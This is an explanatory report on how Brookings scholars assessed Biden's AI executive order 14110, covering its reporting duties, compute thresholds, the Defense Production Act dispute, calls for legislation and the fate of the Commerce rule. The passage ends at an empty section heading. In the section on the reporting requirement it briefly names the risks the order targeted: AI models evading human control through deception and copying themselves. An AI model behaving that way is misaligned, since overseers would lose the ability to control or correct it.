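# Brookings scholars on Biden's AI executive order, from its signing to its revocation

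## What the order did and who at Brookings commented on it

Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was President Joe Biden's main policy action on artificial intelligence (AI). Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, began to assess the order the week Biden signed it, when fourteen contributors wrote short comments for Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* (the "2023 collection").

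Most of the Brookings scholars who commented on Order 14110 approved of it. Many also called on Congress to legislate, because a president's instructions have limited reach. They disagreed about compelling companies to act. John Villasenor objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president compel companies to act for national defence. Mark MacCarthy, by contrast, thought that outside national security Biden relied too much on voluntary standards, which are published practices that companies may ignore without legal penalty.

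### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It relies on powers the president already has under the Constitution or statutes, so it cannot raise a tax or give a regulator authority that Congress has withheld. The last section of Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), acknowledges these limits by requiring agencies to act "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". The same section rules out lawsuits against the government based on the order alone.

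An executive order binds officials, such as department heads, who must follow the president's lawful instructions. A private company has to comply only if a statute lets the government compel it and the president tells officials to use that statute. Most companies are therefore affected indirectly, through the terms of a federal contract or grant, or through a regulation that an agency writes later.

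Congress can override an executive order and a court can strike one down, but a later president can revoke one simply by signing another. Trump did so on the first day of his new term, as the law firm Wiley explained in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Revocation ends an order's instructions but doesn't undo work that agencies have finished. According to Axios' *Trump rolls back Biden AI executive order* (2025), agencies had already put much of Order 14110 into effect, but leading developers no longer had to share safety-test results.

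### The priorities and the timetable

Section 2 of Order 14110 sets out eight priorities. The first six are to make AI safe and secure, promote innovation and competition, ensure that workers share in the benefits, advance equity and civil rights, protect consumers, and guard privacy and civil liberties. The seventh is for the federal government to manage the risks of its own AI use and hire people who understand the technology, and the eighth is for the United States to lead other countries towards common safeguards.

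These are statements of policy. The work lies in the later sections, where Biden assigned tasks to named officials, usually with a deadline. Counts of the tasks differ. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), which calls the order the most comprehensive of several on AI since 2016, puts them at more than a hundred across more than fifty agencies. The figure in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is 150. A few examples give an idea of the spread:

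| Deadline | Official | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (29 November 2023) | Secretary of Transportation | Have a departmental council assess the need for guidance on AI in transport |
| 90 days (28 January 2024) | Secretary of Commerce | Require reports from AI developers and owners of very large computing clusters |
| 150 days (28 March 2024) | Director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI |
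| 180 days (27 April 2024) | Secretary of Labor | Publish best practices for employers who use AI |
| 270 days (26 July 2024) | Secretary of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Establish guidelines for developing and testing safe AI |
| 365 days (29 October 2024) | Attorney General | Report to the president on AI in criminal justice |
| 540 days (22 April 2025) | Director of the National Science Foundation | Establish at least four new AI research institutes |

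*Comparative Global AI Regulation* records that agencies had met the 180-day and 270-day deadlines by the autumn of 2024. In Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered on its promises?* (2024; the "anniversary collection"), Brookings commentator Cameron Kerry described the deadlines as running up to 270 days. The longest was 540 days, and it fell three months after Trump revoked the order.

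The OMB guidance covered the government's own use and purchase of AI. Biden wanted every agency to appoint a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer and to follow minimum practices wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. The practices listed in the order include checking data quality, looking for discrimination, telling people that an agency is using AI, and letting a human reconsider an adverse decision. OMB's final guidance, issued in March 2024, called these uses "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. It did not cover national security systems, for which Biden ordered a separate memorandum.

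### Instructions, requests and duties

The verb in each passage of the order shows how much force that passage had. The order uses "shall" for departments under the president's direct control, which made a task mandatory but not always demanding. The Secretary of State, for example, had to "consider" starting new rules on the skills of exchange visitors but did not have to start them.

Congress set up independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, at some distance from the White House. The order's definition of "agency" in section 3 excludes them, and Biden could only encourage them to act. Under section 7.3, for example, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance on tenant-screening systems that may break fair-housing or credit-reporting law, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's director "is encouraged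 to" do so. Aaron Klein, writing in the anniversary collection, called the exclusion of independent regulators a common practice for executive orders.

The order placed few duties on companies. The main one was the reporting requirement in section 4.2, which required AI developers and owners of very large computing clusters to give information to the Commerce Department. In the same section, Biden relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to direct Commerce to propose regulations for cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power. These would require US providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities.

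Other passages could have led to binding rules later. For instance, Biden told officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* points out that how much of this reached developers depended on how agencies interpreted their instructions. The order did not require developers to get a licence or, as Axios' *AI+* (2023) observed two days after the signing, to disclose the sources of their training data.

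### The reporting requirement, step by step

Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start demanding information from AI companies under the Defense Production Act. The companies' duty to provide it came from the Secretary's demand, not directly from the order.

It fell on any company that was developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", or that had shown an intent to develop one. The term covers a large, general AI model that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. Section 3 gives the full definition, and a model has to meet all of it:

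- Its training uses broad data and generally relies on self-supervision, which means that the model learns from patterns in the data itself, for example by predicting missing words, and not from labels that people have added.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- It is useful across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

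The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such dangerous abilities meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching them.

These companies had to report on three subjects on an ongoing basis. These included their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also included the model's weights, the parameters that determine its outputs. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model, so the government wanted to know who owned them, who held them and how the company guarded them.

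Finally, companies had to report the results of "red-team" safety tests, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its flaws, and describe what they had done in response. NIST was to write guidance for such tests. Until it did, companies had to report any they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the possibility that a model might copy itself. Section 4.2 required disclosure but gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a training run or block the release of a model that tested badly.

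Under a separate, simpler rule, any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

Biden left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough to count, and to update the definition regularly. Until then the order's own thresholds applied:

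| What | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Machines in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second |

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The first two thresholds measure the total arithmetic used to make a model, while the one for clusters is mostly about speed. A cluster that performed 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10²⁶. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a training run of that size would take longer, probably several weeks. The cluster rule therefore covered the sites where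 a developer could train a reportable model in a reasonable time.

The threshold for biological models, which are trained on sequences such as DNA, is a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. The same cluster at full speed would pass it in under 17 minutes. The order does not explain the difference. Presumably its drafters thought that a much smaller model of this kind could still help someone design a pathogen.

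The definition depends mainly on what a model can do, while the thresholds are based on the amount of computing used to train it. Computing is far easier to measure, and a company can estimate it before training begins, which suits a rule that covers planned models. But computing is only a proxy for danger, so until the Secretary set other conditions, a general model with dangerous abilities fell outside the interim rule if its training had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

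### Brookings and its commentators

Brookings describes its research as nonpartisan and takes no common position on Order 14110. Its publications carry a notice that each one represents only its authors' views. Turner Lee (2024) disclosed in *How the White House Executive Order on AI ensures an effective governance regime* that Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop large AI models, are general, unrestricted donors to Brookings. She stated that no donation had influenced her findings.

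Much of the commentary came from people connected with Brookings' *Center for Technology Innovation*, which studies technology policy and is part of the Governance Studies programme. Nicol Turner Lee was the center's director and a senior fellow in Governance Studies. She researches technology regulation and the effects of AI on vulnerable groups. Darrell West, a political scientist and a senior fellow at the center, had earlier run Governance Studies, according to Brookings' *Darrell M. West* page. Tom Wheeler was a visiting fellow who had chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, according to Brookings' *Tom Wheeler* page.

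Kerry, a distinguished visiting fellow, had been general counsel and acting secretary of the Commerce Department, which had the most to do under section 4.2. He worked on privacy and on international cooperation over AI. MacCarthy and Villasenor were nonresident senior fellows, which at Brookings usually means a scholar's main job is elsewhere. MacCarthy taught at Georgetown University, and Villasenor was a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles.

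"Brookings scholars" is a loose label, since some contributors worked for other organizations. Courtney Radsch, who wrote for both collections, directed a center at the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly power. The institute republished part of her comment as *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* Two of the three people who wrote a November 2023 article on the order worked for Data & Society, a research institute.

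The main pieces, in order of date, are these:

- **Week of 30 October 2023:** the 2023 collection. Kerry's comment refers to "Monday's Executive Order" and to a British summit "this week", which places the writing in the days just after the signing.
- **3 November 2023:** a podcast interview with Turner Lee, Brookings' *Unpacking President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence* (2023).
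- **16 November 2023:** Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023), in *How the AI executive order and OMB memo introduce accountability for artificial intelligence*.
- **21 March 2024:** Turner Lee's testimony to a House subcommittee. This is the date in the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024); the Brookings page has 20 March.
- **Early November 2024:** the anniversary collection, by Klein, Kerry, Radsch, MacCarthy, Sorelle Friedler and Turner Lee.
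- **31 July 2025:** Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025).
- **31 July 2025:** Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, a collection with Friedler and Kerry among its contributors. The date comes from a listing by the Arizona Board of Regents.
- **9 February 2026:** Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*.
- **By 1 April 2026:** an article by Wheeler and Bill Baer on the National Policy Framework on Artificial Intelligence.

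## The argument that only Congress could finish the work

Wheeler argued that Congress should legislate because the president had too little authority to oversee AI and a successor could cancel whatever he did. West applied this argument to election disinformation, and Turner Lee and her colleague Jack Malamud identified bills for Congress to take up first. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted only narrow AI laws, none of which did what these scholars had asked for.

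### Wheeler's argument

Wheeler's comment in Brookings' 2023 collection opens with praise. He compared AI to the Hydra, the many-headed monster of Greek myth, and called the order an "awe-inspiring attempt" to strike at each of the heads. The administration's speed impressed him. So did its break with decades of a hands-off approach to digital technology, social media included. "But it isn't enough," he went on, and his reasons run roughly as follows:

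1. The president can compel companies where a statute allows it, as with the reporting requirement, which Wheeler thought the most consequential part of the order.
2. The president can also direct the government's own use and purchase of AI, and ask regulators to apply their existing powers to fraud and discrimination that involve AI.
3. Beyond this his "mandatory authority runs dry". On everything else, agencies could offer only guidance and standards, which Wheeler considered useful but unenforceable.
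4. The next president can overturn the order "with the stroke of a pen".
5. Congress therefore has to supply the tools for lasting oversight.

Wheeler also pointed to a gap in the reporting requirement. He wrote that anyone with a "beefy laptop" could modify free open-source models for good or bad. Congress would face the same difficulty, because even if it outlawed a harmful use of such a model, officials would still have to find the user.

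### The courts as a second obstacle

Less than two months before Biden signed the order, Wheeler (2023) and a co-author who had also worked at the Federal Communications Commission described a problem that even an act of Congress might not solve. Their Brookings article, *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), concerns a rule that courts use to limit federal agencies. Under the doctrine, an agency that wants to decide a matter of vast "economic and political significance" must show "clear congressional authorization" and can't rely on a general grant of power.

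The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The agency took this as authority to make plants change how they generated electricity, but the Court held that the wording was too broad to support such a plan. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress deliberately writes broad mandates so that an expert agency can respond to new and big problems.

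AI is the kind of new and big problem she had in mind. Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren had proposed a Digital Consumer Protection Commission in a 158-page bill covering issues from competition to national security. Wheeler and his co-author supported the general direction but thought nobody knew whether the commission's decisions would survive in court. Chief Justice John Roberts had reserved the doctrine for "extraordinary cases", yet the Court had used it against government actions on housing, vaccination and student loans. Justice Neil Gorsuch would apply it to any rule that required billions of dollars in private spending, which could include many AI rules. Wheeler and his co-author expected decades of litigation and feared that the uncertainty would deter investment in the companies most willing to meet higher standards.

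They saw three ways round the doctrine. The first, in which they had little faith, was to hope that the Court would use it only against Democratic policies. The second was for Congress to spell out every important power in the statute. But both men had taken part in the negotiations over the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and in their experience it took vague passages to win the necessary votes. The third, which they called "underrated", was to use the government's buying power. Federal, state and local governments could limit their purchases of AI services to companies that kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. A ratings agency could then help other large buyers choose responsible suppliers. Both men thought the Court would find it difficult to interfere with any of this.

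The September article makes the October comment look a little too simple. A president already controls federal purchasing, so one of Wheeler's own remedies did not need Congress. Biden used some of that power in the order. If the doctrine is as broad as Wheeler feared, a short law telling an agency to make AI safe would also be open to challenge. Congress would have to settle much of the detail itself, which makes a bill hard to pass.

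Legal scholars dispute the doctrine. *The Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the Court's reasons for it do not withstand scrutiny, but lower courts must still apply it. Brookings' *As technology races forward* cites a second ruling that weakened agencies, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, which was about fishing, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

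### West's forecast for the 2024 elections

West applauded the order as "long overdue" but thought it did too little about disinformation. He expected a "tsunami of disinformation" in the 2024 elections. Generative AI had made fake videos and false narratives easier to produce, and he believed several foreign governments already had a preferred winner.

The order's main answer to fake content was watermarking, which marks a piece of content to show where it came from. Biden directed agencies to watermark their official content. This helps a citizen confirm that a message really comes from, say, the tax authority, but it does not help them identify a fake video of a candidate, because the candidate's genuine videos carry no government mark either. West objected that, without new legislation, the order could not deal with AI content from private or foreign sources. He asked Congress to require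 disclosure of AI-generated material in campaign communications and to extend the order's rules to non-governmental and foreign entities.

Some of West's evidence had little to do with AI. He cited the Israel-Hamas war, in which people were passing off old videos as new and footage from other regions as coming from the Middle East. A rule on labelling AI content would not cover either practice.

Observers disagreed about how bad disinformation was in the 2024 campaign. In Axios' *Measuring disinformation in elections is becoming outdated* (2024), an expert said of foreign disinformation, "Overall, it was a nothing burger," though he added that preventive work may have been the reason. The Hill's *Disinformation from adversaries and Americans swamped 2024 election* called the election a new high for foreign influence efforts. An elections expert told News From The States that AI, social media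 and a network of influencers had helped spread misinformation in the final weeks.

These are impressions of the campaign as a whole. Testing what West said about generative AI would require knowing how much of the false material was made with it and how many people that material misled, which opinion polls can't measure. Nelson and West (2024), in *Foreign influence operations in the 2024 elections*, cited polls in which 70% of Americans worried about the effect of fake news and 58% said AI-generated news had deceived them. People often can't tell whether a picture or article was made with AI, so the second figure is better evidence of alarm than of deception.

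Two days after the vote, West returned to the subject in *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024). He found the campaign "rife with organized efforts to sway voters" and argued that false claims had damaged Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent, on immigration, crime and the economy. His main evidence was the gap between public opinion and official figures. Voters took a dismal view of the economy, for example, although the figures for inflation, unemployment and growth looked much better. This gap is consistent with successful disinformation but doesn't show that disinformation caused it. West himself listed fears about inflation and the border among the reasons for Trump's victory.

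West's examples offer even less support for the claim about AI. They include the story that immigrants were eating cats and dogs, which needed no technology, and a Russian video of a man posing as a Haitian immigrant who had voted in two counties. West called the video fake but did not say that AI had produced it. He makes a fair case that there was a lot of disinformation in 2024, but only a weak one that generative AI caused it. His remedies included better content moderation and training in spotting fakes, but he did not repeat his call for a disclosure law.

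### The bills that Turner Lee and Malamud wanted first

In January 2024, just over nine months before the election, Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) made a more practical case for legislation in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*. Like Wheeler, they warned that the nonbinding parts of the order could remain "toothless and transitory". They also feared that if Congress left regulation to others, a patchwork of rules would leave companies and consumers uncertain. The European Union had just agreed on its AI Act, and US state lawmakers had introduced over 440% more AI bills in 2023 than in 2022.

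The authors wrote that Congress had "yet to pass any legislation on AI", which was too sweeping. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, for example, had already set up a programme to coordinate federal research. What Congress had not passed was a law to regulate the technology. It did have plenty of bills to choose from, and the article describes these five:

| Bill | Introduced | Sponsors | What it would do |
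|---|---|---|---|
| REAL Political Ads Act | May 2023 | Democrats | Require a disclaimer on political ads with AI-generated images or video |
| National AI Commission Act | June 2023 | Both parties | Create a commission to recommend steps towards regulation |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | September 2023 | Both parties | Ban deceptive AI content about federal candidates |
| AI Labeling Act | October 2023 | Both parties | Require clear notices on AI-generated content |
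| NO FAKES Act | October 2023 | Both parties | Protect performers from unauthorised digital replicas |

Turner Lee and Malamud advised Congress to start with small, quick measures on transparency in opaque AI systems and on automated decisions that affect democracy. They thought the commission bill "could be a good place to start". Alternatively, Congress could put the coming election first and pass the Protect Elections bill. They also wanted progress on watermarks, but cautioned that the technology had limited potential.

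Of the two leading suggestions, only the Protect Elections bill would have created an enforceable rule. A commission might have helped the parties agree, but it would have produced recommendations, and the authors had complained that so much of the order was only advice.

### What a statute could add: a worked example

Senators Josh Hawley, Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Susan Collins introduced the Protect Elections bill on 13 September 2023, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2023). That was almost seven weeks before Biden signed the order. The details below come from the version Klobuchar reintroduced in March 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025).

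Suppose that a week before an election, a political group spreads an AI-made recording in which a Senate candidate seems to admit taking a bribe. Order 14110 would not have helped the candidate, because it placed no duty on a group that is not a federal agency and does not develop large AI models.

Under the bill the candidate could sue the group in court. To win, he or she would have to prove three things:

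- **The recording is AI-made and deceptive.** Machine learning generated or altered it, it appears authentic, and a reasonable person would believe that the candidate had really spoken the words.
- **The group acted knowingly.** Someone who passed the recording on in the belief that it was genuine would probably not break the law.
- **The group had a forbidden purpose**, either to influence an election or to raise money.

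The candidate would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim must be more likely true than false. The court could order the group to stop distributing the recording, and would give such a request priority over other business. The candidate could also seek damages and legal fees. News organisations could still report on the recording if they made clear that it was false or of doubtful authenticity. The bill exempts satire and parody altogether.

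Even a fast court might act too late in the last week of a campaign. The bill also would not have covered much of what West described in 2024. It might have covered the image of Harris hugging the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, if AI had produced it and the people spreading it knew it was fake. It would not have covered the story about cats and dogs. The supposed Haitian voter was not a candidate, so probably no one could have sued over the video, and an American court order has little force in Russia.

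The bill also carries a constitutional risk because the First Amendment strongly protects political speech. It contains a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down part of it.

### Reach and permanence

Wheeler combined two complaints, that the order covered too little and that it might not last. A law could fix either problem without fixing the other.

Wheeler was largely right about the reach of presidential power. The example shows how Congress can place a duty on private people that a president could not create alone. But how far a president can go alone also depends on how boldly he uses old statutes. Biden used one for the reporting requirement, and Trump's administration used one in June 2026 when it turned to export controls to restrict access to new AI models. The president therefore had somewhat more authority left than Wheeler thought. Tech Policy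 Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quotes the response of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who complained that officials were choosing company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection is a different argument for legislation, that existing powers can give a president too much discretion.

Wheeler had warned that the order might not last, and Trump revoked it less than fifteen months after it was signed. A statute is harder to undo, since repeal normally takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. It can still fail if Congress withholds money, a court narrows it, or an administration doesn't enforce it.

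How Congress writes a statute therefore matters as much as whether it passes one. The Defense Production Act remained law after January 2025, but it only permitted the president to demand reports, so the duty to report ended when a new president stopped demanding them. MacCarthy's proposal to give existing agencies new powers would leave some of that discretion to whoever ran them. The Protect Elections bill would impose its ban directly and let candidates go to court themselves, so a hostile administration couldn't cancel the ban or block its enforcement.

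### What Congress has enacted

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Congress had enacted no law granting broad authority to regulate AI, only more targeted provisions. The most notable was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. The act is the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that runs to 3 August 2026.

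Congress has also put AI provisions into larger bills. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires intelligence agencies to track how safe, effective and fair their AI models are, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reported, calling the guardrails "very limited". Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package*, describe further provisions in a spending law of February 2026. Measured against what the Brookings authors wanted, the record is thin:

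| Request | What Congress had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Enforceable oversight of AI (Wheeler) | No general law; a House discussion draft on leading developers |
| Disclosure of AI content in campaigns (West) | No law; a House bill introduced in 2026 |
| The order's rules extended to private and foreign entities (West) | No law |
| A national AI commission (Turner Lee and Malamud) | No law |
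| A ban on deceptive AI content about candidates (Turner Lee and Malamud) | No law; bill reintroduced in 2025 |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Congress can place duties on private companies when both parties agree about the harm, but it covers sexual images, not political deepfakes. The closest match to West's request is the AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026, which would require a clear statement on campaign communications that contain substantial AI-generated material. The closest match to Wheeler's is probably the discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits twice a year.

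Party leaders greeted that proposal "with a shrug", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that AI companies could slow down without the government telling them to, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for immediate action. The parties also disagreed over whether a federal law should override state rules. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

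The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it still unclear what kind of AI legislation would follow, and some incoming committee leaders were already resisting a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so unless the Protect Elections bill passes before then, its sponsors will have to introduce it for a third time.

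## Whether the order compelled too much or too little

In Brookings' 2023 collection, scholars disagreed about Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to impose requirements on AI companies. Villasenor thought Biden had stretched the act too far, while Wheeler and Anton Korinek welcomed the result. MacCarthy complained that the rest of the order demanded too little.

### Villasenor's objections

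Villasenor liked the order's new research institutes and easier visas, which he expected to enlarge the AI workforce. But he called the order's use of the Defense Production Act a "problematic expansion" of a law that Congress had passed to help produce goods and services for national security. Earlier presidents had also used the act for purposes far from the original one, and he thought Biden continued the trend by basing a "comprehensive new regulatory framework" on it.

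Villasenor also thought the required reports on model weights and computing clusters amounted to a "target list" for any foreign adversary planning espionage or a large cyberattack. He hoped the government would keep the information safe but found its record "not particularly encouraging".

A central database of each company's defences would let a thief steal all of those details in one break-in. They would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the names of the American companies that train the largest models, which it could probably learn without the Commerce Department.

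Wheeler, by contrast, considered the same provision the order's most consequential step. Korinek, an economist, had joined a call earlier in 2023 to regulate "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. He was glad the administration took their safety risks so seriously and wrote that he would "sleep a little better tonight". Neither discussed whether the act authorised the requirement or how officials would protect the data, so the 2023 collection contains no reply to Villasenor.

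### The House hearing of March 2024

Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, cited Villasenor's "target list" as she opened a subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She called Biden's use of the act "quite frankly, illegal". Three of the four witnesses also thought Biden had gone too far: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute. Nicol Turner Lee, the Democrats' witness, defended the order.

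Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the fullest legal case. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that Biden could direct the government's own use of AI. He gave three reasons why the Defense Production Act could not support the reporting requirement:

1. The act exists to spur production for national defence. Presidents typically use it to put government contracts at the front of the queue, and sometimes to pay for extra capacity. The reporting requirement would produce only "reams of filings" and might discourage companies from building the largest models.
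2. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and Congress was considering dozens of AI bills. A president cannot get ahead of it with a general reference to the act.
3. The act is for emergencies, and there was no emergency. The United States led the world in AI, and the order itself described AI's abilities as advancing at "rapid speed". The new duties also had no end date.

Thierer agreed that Biden had turned a law for encouraging production "on its head", and cited a letter from twenty state attorneys general making the same complaint. But his main concern was competition. He argued that American technology companies had come to dominate the world because Congress and the Clinton administration let them try new ideas without asking permission. He said Biden's order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", while developers in China, Saudi Arabia and the United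 Arab Emirates faced no such duties. Chilson added that companies might keep their models small to avoid reporting, or move abroad.

Like Wheeler, Thierer noted how easily another president could change the order and concluded that Congress should legislate. He wanted a much lighter law, though, and one that would override many state rules.

Turner Lee replied that the order was "preparation" and not overreach. Her written testimony says it built on earlier steps, including the White House's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022 and voluntary commitments by seven leading companies in July 2023. She expected clear guidance to help companies innovate because they would know what the government wanted. She said the United States had stood back on 5G mobile networks and then had to catch up with China. If it did the same with AI, in her view, American companies would have to follow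 other countries' rules.

Turner Lee said that the Defense Production Act supported only certain parts of the order, and that Biden had used it because Congress had failed to act. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed that a president may have to act when Congress does not. William Timmons, a Republican, answered that Congress's slowness "does not give the President the right to legislate for us".

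Timmons had the better legal argument, because Congress's failure to pass a new law does not broaden an old one. Turner Lee explained why Biden wanted to use the act, but she needed an argument from its wording to show that he was entitled to. The Commerce Department provided one almost six months later.

The witnesses spent less time on Villasenor's fear of theft. Mace pointed out that hackers had broken into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account the year before, and asked whether the department could keep companies' secrets from China. Thierer and Chilson said it could not, while Turner Lee said it could but didn't explain why.

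### What the Commerce Department did with the power

The department started with a survey of AI companies. Raimondo said in January 2024 that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to question them, as Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported. The department sent the survey on 26 January, two days before the order's deadline, and required responses from companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

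In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made such reports regular. The text in the Federal Register (2024) sets out these steps:

1. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had carried out a training run above the order's general threshold or acquired a large computing cluster, or if it planned to do so within six months.
2. The bureau would send questions on the subjects listed in the order. The company would have 30 days to answer.
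3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row, after which it could stop.

The bureau also wanted to raise the network speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

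#### The legal argument

The bureau relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know whether suitable models would be available, and whether they were reliable and secure, before deciding whether to support their development.

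This answers Chilson's first point well, because reports can inform decisions about production even though they produce nothing themselves. His third point also looks weaker, since the passage the bureau quoted from section 705 contains no reference to an emergency.

The bureau also had a precedent for using the act to collect information from companies. At the hearing, Representative Tim Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the act for this purpose rather than to encourage production. Neither Chilson nor Thierer knew of a case, apart from a recent request to AI companies that Chilson had heard about. Yet Chilson wrote in his testimony that section 705 is most commonly used for assessments of industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) also refers to the bureau's "long history"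 of surveying the defence industry.

The bureau's argument is less convincing for some safety tests. The armed forces need to know whether a model is reliable, but whether it could help a terrorist make a biological weapon has less to do with defence production. The bureau argued that industry had to prepare for such misuse and that the government might need to invest in countermeasures. A judge might have accepted this, because the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. Even so, it was fair to call quarterly reports on such subjects an "expansion".

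#### The burden and the risk of theft

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources. It expected the reports to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly two months' work for one employee.

These are the bureau's own figures, and they leave out what a company would lose if its secrets leaked. But they make it hard to believe that the paperwork alone would have held back American AI. Moving abroad to avoid the rule would also have been harder than Chilson suggested. The proposed rule covered the foreign branches of American companies, so opening an office overseas would not have been enough to escape it.

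Villasenor's fear of theft is better founded. The bureau itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. By then it already had the answers to its January survey. The Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to disclose such answers, but that prohibition does not prevent hackers from stealing them.

#### The end of the rule

The proposed reporting rule never took effect. After the public comments came in, LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, thought a court challenge was unlikely and expected the reporting requirement to last unless the next administration scrapped it. Trump then revoked Order 14110, and DLA Piper (2025) reported that he also intended to review all of Biden's guidance on AI. FR Tracker, an automated index of federal rules, still lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced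 Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) only as a proposal.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the Defense Production Act could support the reporting requirement. Thierer cited a lawsuit over the order that the AFP Foundation, a conservative group, announced in January 2024, but it does not seem to have led to a judgment on this question. A future president could therefore use the Act to impose a similar requirement, with the same legal uncertainty.

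### MacCarthy's opposite complaint

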